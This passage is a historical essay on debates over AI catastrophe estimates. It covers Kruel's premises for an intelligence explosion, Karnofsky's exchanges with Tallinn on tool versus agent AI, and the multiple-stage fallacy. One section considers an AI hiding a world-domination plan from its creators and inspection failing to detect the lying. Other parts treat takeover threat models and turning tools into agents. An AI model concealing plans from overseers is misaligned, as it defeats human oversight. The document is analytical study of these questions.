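Kruel also distrusted the numbers themselves. He wrote that if nobody had ever studied the safety of particle accelerators, a few convincing blog posts might lead him to put the chance that one would destroy the universe at 20%, and he would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A commenter defended the 20%, arguing that if one in five such alarms is real, 20% is the right figure for each of them until someone investigates. But that argument depends on a record of similar alarms, and all alarms about the end of the world have so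 far been false, though nobody would have survived to record a true one. Kruel accepted that sound arguments were enough to justify more research, "but not much more".

### What utilitymonster had asked for

One reader of the supermarket post pointed out that Kruel had shown only that the case for AI risk might depend on several conditions all being true. To argue that the risk was low, the reader said, Kruel would have to name those conditions. A LessWrong user called utilitymonster gave him an opportunity to do so.

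In *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk*, utilitymonster noted a common complaint, that the Institute had never argued for its "Big Scary Idea" as clearly as Chalmers had argued for the singularity. The Big Scary Idea was that AGI leads to catastrophe by default. The post offered a version with seven premises, here in shortened form:

1. At some point, the most powerful AI will go very quickly from a harmless level to superintelligence.
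2. It will maximise a goal function, meaning a rule that scores outcomes.
3. It will then have a decisive advantage over everyone else, unless people use adequate controls.
4. People will not use adequate controls.
5. An AI with a decisive advantage will ruin civilisation unless its goals stably match ours.
6. Its goals will not match ours unless the first team to build it prepares adequately.
7. The first team will not prepare adequately.

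If all seven premises are true, civilisation is ruined. utilitymonster asked whether the structure contained errors, whether anyone had a better one, and which premises seemed weakest. Someone who gives each premise an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all seven together a probability of 0.8⁷, or 21%. That is the lowest probability they can consistently give the conclusion, which could also come true without some of the premises, for example if AI became dangerous gradually.

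One reply offered a shorter argument about Chalmers's AI++, or superintelligence. It argued that superintelligence will come, that it will ruin civilisation if its goals differ significantly from ours, and that they will differ without a massive effort. The conclusion is only that civilisation will be ruined without that effort, so an estimator must still judge how likely the effort is. Another commenter was almost certain that any precautions would fail, and compared the task to writing the first autopilot and then flying in the plane on the program's first run. A third warned that people often rig such estimates by treating terms as completely independent or dependent without good reason. Kruel said in the same discussion that he was drafting a list of everything that had to be true for the Institute to be the best choice for a donor.

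### The five premises of an intelligence explosion

Kruel published the list in 2012 as *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. utilitymonster had asked for premises that were together sufficient for a catastrophe, but Kruel listed premises that he considered necessary for the Institute to be a worthwhile charity. Five of them concern an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" in LessWrong slang.

| | Premise | One of Kruel's doubts |
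|---|---|---|
| P1 | Fast self-improvement is logically possible | Extra computing power may bring sharply diminishing returns |
| P2 | It is physically possible | Theories of intelligence are too abstract to tell us about real machines |
| P3 | It is economically feasible | It may cost far too much |
| P4 | It is the default outcome of building AGI | Designers would set limits on what the AI does |
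| P5 | People will develop AGI quickly | Slow development would let people learn from small mistakes |

Much of the discussion of P1 is about whether thinking faster is enough to gain power. Kruel imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back in time to defeat the Roman Empire. He thought they would fail even with machine guns, because they would run out of ammunition and could not make more without modern industry. One reader asked him to imagine 530 Spaniards instead, an allusion to Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire. Another noted that the Romans had sulphur and charcoal, and probably the saltpetre needed to turn them into gunpowder. This reader added that an AI would not have to build a civilisation, because it would arrive in an existing one. Cortés also depended on what was already there, since local allies made up most of his army.

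Kruel also doubted that a mind with simple goals could make great discoveries. He thought such discoveries came from societies of people with different aims, who try many unpromising things and run experiments that nobody can hurry. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, studied fractals without knowing that film-makers would later use them to draw landscapes. A critic replied that simple chess and Go programs regularly find fascinating moves, and that a program can run its own experiments in evolution.

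In the 2010 discussion, a commenter had already pointed Kruel to a chess program rated about 400 points above Garry Kasparov's peak. Kruel thought chess was too far from the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. This was a reasonable answer about a program that could only play chess, but it is less convincing now that a single system can do many kinds of intellectual work.

For P3 he used the example of antimatter. Half a gram would make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but producing that much would take two billion years. The example shows that something can be physically possible but impractical. This may not be true of self-improvement, because physicists know what it takes to produce antimatter, but nobody knew what it would take to make an AI more intelligent.

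Kruel's case against P4 begins with an AI that designs paperclips. It would be dangerous only if its designers were skilled enough to make it capable of taking over the universe but careless enough to set no limits on the time, space and energy it uses, a combination Kruel thought unlikely. A company like Apple that built a question-answering machine would not want it to devote the universe's resources to checking that 1 + 1 is 2. He also argued that an AI will not care about being switched off unless someone programs it to. Salamon and Muehlhauser had given a reason to expect the opposite, since more intelligence and resources help with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't make any when it is off. P4 therefore depends largely on whether designers can specify limits that still hold once the AI is very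 capable.

Kruel gave none of the premises a number. He wrote only that the probability of an intelligence explosion was the probability that all five were true:

P(FOOM) = P(P1 and P2 and P3 and P4 and P5)

### Premises that overlap

One critic objected that the premises were not independent. P3 implies P2, and P2 implies P1, because anything economically feasible is physically possible and anything physically possible is logically possible. The three should therefore count only once. If a reader gives each of them 70%, the probability that all three are true is 70%. Treating them as independent gives 0.7³, or 34%.

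The same is true when the figures differ, as when a reader thinks fast self-improvement is 90% likely to be logically possible, 80% likely to be physically possible, and 70% likely to be economically feasible.

| | Probability on its own | Probability given the premises before it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 90% | 90% |
| P2 | 80% | 88.9% |
| P3 | 70% | 87.5% |
| Product | 50.4% | 70% |

The right-hand column gives the correct answer, which is the figure for P3. Using the middle column would cut the estimate by more than a quarter.

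However, these premises overlap only in part. Kruel also included in P1 the claim that running a simple algorithm fast is enough to overpower humanity, and in P3 the claim that an AGI could acquire the resources and technology it needs. Neither follows from the feasibility of self-improvement. His list thus counts one condition three times and does not list these two separately.

Another commenter thought Kruel's formula was wrong "because the premises aren't independent", and offered a replacement:

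P(P1) × P(P2|P1) × P(P3|P1 and P2) × P(P4|P1 and P2 and P3) × P(P5|P1 and P2 and P3 and P4)

By the chain rule, this equals P(P1 and P2 and P3 and P4 and P5), so the commenter had not corrected an error. The objection would apply to P(P1) × P(P2) × P(P3) × P(P4) × P(P5), the product of unconditional probabilities used in the middle column of the table. Kruel did not write that, but a reader could easily make the mistake by giving each heading a probability separately and then multiplying.

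### Premises that are not needed

The critic who noticed the overlap also denied that P4 and P5 were necessary. An intelligence explosion can happen without being the default outcome, and it could still happen in a thousand years if people develop AGI slowly. Kruel included P5 because he thought slow development would give people time to learn from their mistakes and solve the problem of friendly AI. That is a reason to expect someone to correct the AI in time, which is the fourth of the usual four stages, rather than a reason to doubt that AI could become superintelligent.

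Unnecessary premises can make an estimate much too low. Suppose there is a 70% chance that P1 to P3 are all true, an explosion is the default outcome in half of those cases, and people develop AGI quickly in 40% of that half. The probability that all five premises are true is then 14% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). Now suppose the speed of development affects only the date of an explosion, and an explosion always happens where it is the default and a fifth of the time in the other half. The probability of an explosion is then 42% (0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)).

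One reader called Kruel's conjunction a lower bound at best, because the 14% leaves out every explosion that happens without P4 or P5. It is a lower bound only if the five premises together are sufficient for an explosion, and Kruel said they were not. He mentioned "many more premises", including that each level of intelligence can handle its own complexity. If some of those are false, even 14% could be too high. An upper limit must be calculated only from premises that are necessary for an explosion. On the figures above, P1 to P3 give an upper limit of 70%.

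An upper limit on the probability of an intelligence explosion is not an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. One reader who liked the post thought it concentrated too much on self-improvement, and recalled Yudkowsky's remark that the arrival of human intelligence was a break with the past even without self-improvement. Another asked how little intelligence an unfriendly AI would need to be extremely deadly. If it would need little more than human intelligence, a catastrophe may not require P1.

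### Would the creators notice?

Under P3, Kruel argued that an AI planning world domination would have to hide its plan from its creators, and that it could not do so. He reasoned that an AI needs a method for predicting what its improved versions will do if it is to improve itself reliably, and that its creators could use the same method to predict the AI. He concluded that "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection."

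A critic asked why, in that case, he couldn't predict the next move of his own chess program. The programmer can read every line, but may have no quicker way to find the move than to run the program. The critic also pointed out that people can write harmful code that looks innocent to anyone who reads it.

Kruel assumed that an AI's builders would understand the algorithms they had written. Today's developers train neural networks instead, and although they can look at every number in a network, they cannot reliably tell from the numbers what it will do. They might therefore fail to catch a system lying even though they can inspect it.

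His premise is also stricter than necessary. The AI's plan doesn't have to remain secret if the creators discover it too late to stop it, or if they approve of it because they expect to benefit. An estimator should therefore estimate the probability that the creators both notice the plan in time and stop it. If they notice in time in 90% of cases and stop it in 80% of those, the plan still goes ahead in 28% of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

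### Whether a donation helps

The second part of the list assumes that P1 to P5 are true and asks what else would make the Institute a worthwhile charity:

- **P6:** The Institute can solve the problem of friendly AI.
- **P7:** It does not increase the risks from AI.
- **P8:** It does not make the outcome worse in other ways.
- **P9:** It makes sense to support the Institute now.

For P6, Kruel supposed that unfriendly AI had a 60% chance of killing everyone and another danger had a 10% chance. AI would then deserve the money only if the problem of friendly AI was more than a sixth as likely to be solved as the other problem. His 2011 post had used more extreme figures, with a 70% risk that people had a one in 10,000 chance of solving and a 10% risk that they had a one in ten chance of solving. Work on the larger risk would then have a 0.007% chance of preventing a catastrophe, while work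 on the smaller one would have a 1% chance, over 140 times as high.

This is a fair warning to anyone who gives to whichever cause has the largest risk, but a donor needs to know how much a gift would change the chance of a solution. One reader suggested rewording P6 in this way, and added that the Institute need not solve the problem itself, since a donation could make it more likely that somebody does. Another noted that the Institute could succeed without solving friendly AI if it prevented everyone from building AGI.

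In P7, Kruel worried that research on friendly AI might make AGI easier to build, and that the Institute might be unable to protect its findings from spies. A critic replied that the Institute could speed up AGI and still do more good than harm. For example, if its work raised the probability of AGI from 50% to 55% but lowered the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe from 40% to 30%, the total risk would fall from 20% to 16.5%, and the donation would still be worthwhile.

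P8 covers outcomes worse than extinction. An almost friendly AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, and the Institute's own staff might misuse their power. One commenter, who thought the Institute's claim to reduce risk was the weakest part of its case, agreed that a faulty friendly AI could be especially dangerous. It might kill people to end their suffering, while an AI with no interest in their welfare might leave them in something like a wildlife preserve. Multiplying probabilities is poorly suited to these outcomes, because an Institute that makes things slightly worse and one that creates a living hell count as the same failure of P8, and a donor has to weigh each outcome by how good or bad it is.

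The critic who had found P1 to P3 redundant said that P9 was the conclusion of the argument, because a donor who accepts that it makes sense to support the Institute now needs no other premise. Kruel had meant the narrower point that research done too early may be wasted because later researchers will have much better tools. Another reader thought Kruel had left out the premise that no other charity could do more good per extra dollar, which he needed because he sometimes wrote of the "best" charity instead of a worthwhile one.

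Reactions to the whole post were just as divided. One reader thought it set a new standard for criticism of the Institute and might become a reference point, while another called it "a pile of false analogies". Kruel had presented it as an informal post that he hoped to improve. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, written after the Institute had become MIRI, he admitted writing most of his posts and comments "in a tearing hurry". He wanted to end a fight that had included the quarrel over "8 lives per dollar", and offered to put a reply of any length from MIRI at the top of any of his blog posts.

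### Kruel's own probability

One reader took the 2012 list to mean that the risk was "incredibly tiny". But in the discussion of *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Kruel had agreed that badly made AI had at least a 20% chance of killing everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 discussion, where he had said that the worst case for a purely artificial intelligence was about as bad as a local nuclear war.

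It also limits how much he could consistently doubt his list. If a catastrophe of this kind requires all five premises, the probability that all five are true must be at least 20%. The five factors in the chain rule must then have a geometric mean of at least 72%, since 0.72⁵ is about 0.2, though some could be lower if others were higher. If P1 to P3 count as one premise, there are only three factors, and their geometric mean must be at least 58%.

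Kruel objected mainly to what people inferred from such a probability. He was uneasy about "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough that, by expected value, you should pay. Kruel wanted to draw a line somewhere and refuse to act on extraordinary conclusions, even if he could not fault the reasoning. A 20% chance of extinction is not comparable to the mugger's threat, but he thought the Institute's supporters went further, for example when they weighed present-day problems against the future colonisation of distant galaxies.

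A commenter asked Kruel what he would rely on instead, and argued that if a method of reasoning is imperfect but still better than intuition, its faults are a reason to look for a better method, not to go back to intuition. Kruel answered that he had no clue, but still felt that something was wrong.

Yudkowsky held that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to name a premise or step they reject. Someone objected that people can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in its design. But physicists have strong independent evidence that no such machine can work, and nobody had comparable evidence against an AI catastrophe.

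Kruel conceded that he could not point to a faulty step and could only voice his discomfort. He also gave a better answer, that someone can consider every premise of an argument highly probable and still consider the conclusion improbable. This is correct if there are enough premises. If there are twenty, each 95% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all are true is only 36%. But Kruel's own list had five premises, and at 95% each, the probability that all are true would still be 77%.

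## Holden Karnofsky's objection as a funder (2011 to 2014)

Kruel's last few premises were about whether a donation to the Institute would do any good. Holden Karnofsky's job was to answer such questions. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell after a few years at a hedge fund, and people repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Institute. GiveWell had concentrated on areas such as international aid, but a new project, GiveWell Labs, allowed it to consider any cause.

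Karnofsky never dismissed the danger. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but in the same post he said he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Institute by telephone in May 2011 and then by email until late June (*Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn, the Skype founder who had offered to match gifts to the Institute, put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his position to that of a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure without asking whether this is the ideal time to look. He argued that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so a mind as far above ours as ours is above an insect's would transform it again.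 He thought the burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who said the Institute's work could not be useful.

Karnofsky thought the work came too early, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected that in any field, people working with computers would surpass unaided humans before computers did so alone. That included the study of intelligence, so researchers would probably have far better tools for thinking about AI safety before anyone built AGI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the picture of a bomb that needed defusing. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions we associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

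Most of the emails are about a design that Karnofsky called "Google Maps AGI". The user gives the program a goal. The program uses a fixed set of data to predict the result of each possible action, scores the results, and displays the best plan along with its likely consequences. It doesn't carry out the plan, just as Google Maps doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky expected AGI to take this form if it appeared suddenly, because nearly all existing software worked this way.

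Tallinn answered that anyone could turn such a program into an agent by adding a simple loop that carries out its recommendations. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the program for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also thought that developers would ask the program to improve its own code, and that rival groups would not want their programs to wait for a person's next question.

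Karnofsky replied that an owner would be afraid to let the program loose, and could get superweapons from its advice alone. He agreed that this made the program enormously dangerous, since a greedy user could take over the world with it. But he still counted the scenario against the Institute, because such a user would ignore research on friendly AI.

Near the end, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no harmful side effects, and would not be used to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10% on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. The heuristic cannot justify the 10% estimate by itself, because the probabilities of three conditions multiply to less than 10% only if their geometric mean is below about 46%.

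Tallinn had also left out the possibilities that Karnofsky considered most likely, including that specialised AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before AGI arrived and that "we just have the whole framework wrong". Karnofsky's argument is disjunctive, because either of these, or the Google Maps design, would be enough to make the work useless. Suppose there is a 60% chance that specialised AI makes the work obsolete. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that the framework is wrong, and if the framework is right, there is an 80% chance of a Google Maps AGI. The work then matters in only 4% of cases (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2). Tallinn could have accepted these invented figures and still supported the Institute, because he thought human survival was at stake.

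Karnofsky conceded that counting conditions would not settle the matter, since anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it seems to depend on indefinitely many conditions all holding. He thought the Institute's usefulness seemed to require many questionable things to be true at once, while Tallinn thought the same of the Google Maps scenario.

### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

A year later, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained to LessWrong's readers why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He objected that its scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". Across the post, he named several conditions for research on friendly AI to matter:

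- **A sudden jump.** AGI arrives before specialised AI has transformed the world or given researchers much better ways to prepare.
- **An agent.** The AGI carries out plans itself. A "tool", such as Google Maps, only shows them to people.
- **A separate problem of friendliness.** Developers can make an AI intelligent without also making it helpful. Karnofsky doubted this because programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how helpful it was.
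- **A theory that works.** An AI designed to be friendly really is friendly when someone switches it on.

Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He also put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute built an all-powerful AGI, even with a proof of its friendliness that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

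Together the two figures imply less than a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that the theory is relevant and also produces a good outcome. But they have different implications for the danger. There is less to fear if ordinary software development produces helpful machines and so makes the theory irrelevant, whereas an all-powerful agent is more dangerous than many of the Institute's supporters believed if even a carefully checked design would probably kill everyone.

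Karnofsky listed other doubts he considered less serious. AGI might be too distant to worry about, it might be less powerful than the Institute supposed, or it might prefer to negotiate. He noted that people are far smarter than mosquitoes and would like to eliminate them in many places, but have not managed to. If these had been his only objections, he would have found the Institute's case strong enough to justify investment.

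### The replies

Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools by pointing out that plenty of software already acts without asking, including factory robots, stock-trading programs and the stability control in cars, because waiting for a person would be too slow. He also thought that a tool would be hard to make safe. A chess computer chooses a move by searching billions of positions, which no person can check. A planner for science or medicine would have the same problem, so its users would have to take much of its advice on trust.

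Asking the program for advice that people understand and that turns out to be accurate creates a new difficulty. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die of it, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. He concluded that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent, so the Institute's work would not be wasted if Karnofsky was right about tools.

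A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* described how tools become agents in ordinary work. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with language models, many of which began by answering questions and now also run code, send email and make purchases. Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first, but developers have been much more willing to turn them into agents than he expected.

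Muehlhauser, who was by then running the Institute, dealt with the charge of conjunction in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that the Institute was not betting on one picture of how AGI would arrive. It wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research future developments were likely to make obsolete. The case for such a team did not require AI to improve itself suddenly, and he reduced it to four steps:

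1. Machines eventually perform most tasks.
2. They do not necessarily do things we like.
3. People can make it more likely that they do.
4. People should start on this now.

This list has fewer specific conditions than Karnofsky's, so each step is easier to accept. It is still a conjunction, and its conclusion is weaker, because someone can accept all four steps without believing that AI will probably kill everyone or that the Institute is the right charity to fund. One reader of the *Reply* thought Muehlhauser had answered only part of the objection. The reader asked whether one AI would take over or many would limit each other, and how large a team it would take to build the first AGI. If it took thousands of people, a small charity would probably lack the resources.

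### Danger and usefulness

Much of this dispute mixes the claim that an AI catastrophe is unlikely with the claim that the Institute would not do much to prevent it. The table shows which claim each condition bears on.

| Condition | Necessary for a catastrophe? | Necessary for the Institute's work to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | Yes | Yes |
| It is far more powerful than people | Yes, by the Institute's route | Yes |
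| It acts by itself instead of advising | No, since people could misuse its advice | Yes for Karnofsky, no for Yudkowsky |
| Ordinary development does not make it friendly | Yes, by the Institute's route | Yes |
| Better tools do not make the research obsolete first | No | Yes |
| The builders use the research | No | Yes |
| The research is correct | No | Yes |
| The Institute is competent enough to produce it | No | Yes |

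The last four conditions all belong to the final stage of the usual chain, in which nobody corrects the AI in time. Doubting them makes a donation look less useful, but it doesn't make a disaster look less likely. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone builds a dangerous AGI, and that only the Institute's research could prevent a disaster. If each of the last four conditions is 50% likely, given the ones before it, the research succeeds in about 6% of the dangerous cases and lowers the risk from 40% to 37.5%. A sceptic who gives each condition 20% instead thinks the research lowers the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, and so puts the remaining risk slightly higher, at about 39.9%.

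Karnofsky had particular doubts about the Institute's competence. When he interviewed its staff in February 2011, they described projects including a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition (Karnofsky 2011). In the 2012 post he complained that the Institute seemed to spend most of its time on activities other than developing AI or a theory of friendliness. He was also troubled by the theft of $118,803 in 2009, over a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticisms of the Institute's past management and listed improvements, which Karnofsky counted in its favour.

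Karnofsky also feared that the Institute might do harm by encouraging people to build agents. If its influence led developers to launch an all-powerful agent instead of a safe tool in one case in a thousand, and such agents were disastrous 90% of the time, the harm would be 0.09 percentage points, more than the whole benefit on the sceptic's figures above. Karnofsky thought it far more likely that the work would have no effect. He still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund until they found a better organisation.

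### Discounting very large expected values

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment that had troubled Kruel. He had explained why he rejected such arguments in two earlier posts.

His method was to treat an estimate of a charity's value as an unreliable measurement. A donor starts with a prior, meaning a belief about how much good charities usually do, and then adjusts it towards the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the smaller the adjustment. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the adjusted value is

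(prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose charities do one unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of one.

| Estimate for a new charity | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 |

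The careful estimate of 5 triples the value the donor assigns to the charity. The rough estimate of a million has almost no effect, even less than the rough estimate of a thousand, because its error is much larger.

However, much of this result comes from the choice of bell curve, which makes a charity a thousand times better than average practically impossible, whatever the evidence. A donor who thinks that charities differ by powers of ten should put the bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as The Uncertain Future did for computing power. Karnofsky's discount also depends on how unreliable the estimate is. Salamon's eight lives per dollar was nearly 13,000 times as good as GiveWell's figure for malaria nets. Suppose the prior is centred on the nets, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. If the error in Salamon's figure has a standard deviation of three powers of ten, the median estimate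 falls from 13,000 times as good as the nets to about 2.6 times. If the error has a standard deviation of only one power of ten, the median falls to about 114 times.

Muehlhauser replied that the Institute's leaders thought the probability of a large impact was far from tiny. They did not defend the argument from tiny probabilities.

### The 2014 conversation and a change of mind

In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), the three found that they agreed about more than their public dispute suggested. Karnofsky complained about people who give an event at least one chance in a thousand because they have no idea whether it will happen. Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain to people what was wrong with that reasoning, and had asked one supporter to stop using low-probability arguments.

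They still disagreed about how to act on uncertain views. Karnofsky did not want a speculative view to dominate another that seemed just as plausible "just because the made-up number in it is bigger". A donor might think it equally likely that a dollar spent on AI saves a thousand lives or none, while a dollar spent on health certainly saves a thousandth of a life. Maximizing expected value would mean giving all the money to AI. Karnofsky said he was closer to giving such views equal weight, which would mean dividing the money. When he understood a subject well enough for the estimates to be robust, he was willing to go with the higher estimate.

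Yudkowsky objected with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer a dollar but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else a million dollars. Each ticket does $10 of expected harm for $1 of benefit. He argued that even altruists would buy the tickets if they gave each possibility influence only in proportion to its probability, because the possible loss would have so little influence on their decision. Karnofsky thought the objection failed, partly because he would treat a well-established probability differently from a guess. Yudkowsky was not very worried about the problem in any case, since he thought of AI as "a mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability".

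Their largest difference was over AI itself. Karnofsky considered AGI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing" if it came. This was compatible with the 90% chance of disaster in his 2012 post, which applied only if someone launched an all-powerful agent without experiments. If 5% of possible futures with AGI went that way, the 90% would add only 4.5 percentage points to the total risk. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different expectations about how AI would turn out explained the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

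By then Karnofsky was moving towards funding the cause. He told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that existential risks were "a great opportunity" and didn't have nearly enough funding, and that GiveWell would probably do something about them.

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote an essay about three issues on which he had changed his mind, including the importance of risks from advanced AI. He had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons to be unconcerned, and that the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one. He gave up that view as he got to know the field better. The same year Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell Labs, made AI risk a major priority under his leadership. It also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research.

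## Does listing more stages push the answer down?

In 2011 Karnofsky conceded to Tallinn that anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it seems to depend on any number of conditions. Yudkowsky gave a general warning about the same point in a Facebook post of March 2016. He wrote that people can make almost any event look improbable by listing several stages on the way to it, giving each a probability, and multiplying. He used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who do it often say they are guarding against the conjunction fallacy, but in the post he renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy.

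### Silver's estimate for Trump

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a fuller version of Yudkowsky's argument, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive, from a "free-for-all" among the candidates to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

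By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not show that 2% was wrong. Yudkowsky allowed that a low figure might have been reasonable in August. He objected to the 25%, because if Trump had survived four stages, he would probably survive the other two.

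The 2% did not come from a statistical model, and Silver had not based it on the numbers, according to Grindley in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. In a post-mortem that May, quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Raising each of six stages from 50% to 71% multiplies the total by about eight, to about 12.5%.

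### The three alleged faults

Yudkowsky's first complaint was that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability of a late stage should be conditional on every earlier stage having happened, but Silver had probably pictured the later contests as they looked to him in August.

Suppose there was an 80% chance in August that Trump was a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that he was a strong one, with a 90% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage was then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 50%, as Silver said. But each stage he passed made it more likely that he was strong.

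| Stage | Silver's figure | Figure given the stages before it | Correct product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 68% | 19.7% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 77% | 15.2% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 83% | 12.6% |
| Endgame | 50% | 87% | 11.0% |

The total is 11%, about seven times Silver's. The last two stages together have a probability of 72%, close to the markets' figure in March. The inputs are invented, and they fit well because they were chosen after the fact. They still show that someone can be right about each stage separately and get a total that is far too low.

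Yudkowsky thought that even people who know the rule fail to follow it, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind less than watching him win them. Silver's later forecasts are consistent with this. In early January he gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance, according to Fortune (2016). Nobody had voted yet, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and the original chain gives 6% after two stages. Silver had therefore raised his estimate of Trump's chances in the later stages, but not nearly enough to reach the 38% that the strong-or-weak model gives at the same point.

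The second complaint was that people leave out alternative routes, so some of the stages they list are not really needed. In Arbital's version, Silver's sixth stage is an example, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. If the convention was a formality in half of the cases where he got through the fifth stage, the last two stages have a joint probability of 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 37.5%, and the total rises from 1.6% to 2.3%. The correction is small, and Yudkowsky's original post had said that alternative routes did not matter much in this case. They matter more when an outcome can easily happen without a listed stage, as with two of Kruel's premises.

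Yudkowsky's third complaint was that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. The more stages there are, the more this costs.

| Probability of each stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

If an event is 90% likely and someone divides it into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of almost 99%. A cautious person who gives each stage 95% gets a total of 60%, and giving each stage 90% produces a total of 35%. Yudkowsky thought that readers of the research on overconfidence were especially likely to make this mistake, because they have learned to distrust a figure like 90%. Yet market prices in March implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention.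 Caution about each stage also produces great confidence about the whole, since anyone who gives each of six stages a 50% chance is 98.4% sure that the event will not happen. A sceptic who wants a low total has a further reason to keep adding stages.

Nate Soares of MIRI noticed a mild case of this in his own answers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he critiqued the 2021 report whose six-stage model Bates later adapted. He first judged a three-stage version of the argument, giving the stages 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His figures for the six-stage version multiplied to 69%. He suspected that Carlsmith's much lower total of about 5% was mostly a product of the method. Giving every stage 50% would produce 1.6% with six stages and 12.5% with three, and 5% lies between those totals.

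Carlsmith's own numbers fit that suspicion less well. When he put the argument in three stages instead of six, his total was still about 5%. If listing more stages had lowered his answer, the three-stage version should have given a considerably higher total. The test is imperfect, because he may have chosen the three figures to match the result he already had.

One LessWrong writer argued in 2023 that missing routes to catastrophe distort an estimate less than people suppose, and that connections between the stages distort it more. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high figure for one stage tended to give high figures for others, though the writer called this very weak evidence. A forecaster who has been wrong about three stages also has reason to trust whoever was right about them, even without understanding why they were right. Carlsmith accepted a version of this. The factors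 he listed as possibly connecting his stages included sudden AI progress, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

### Replies to the charge

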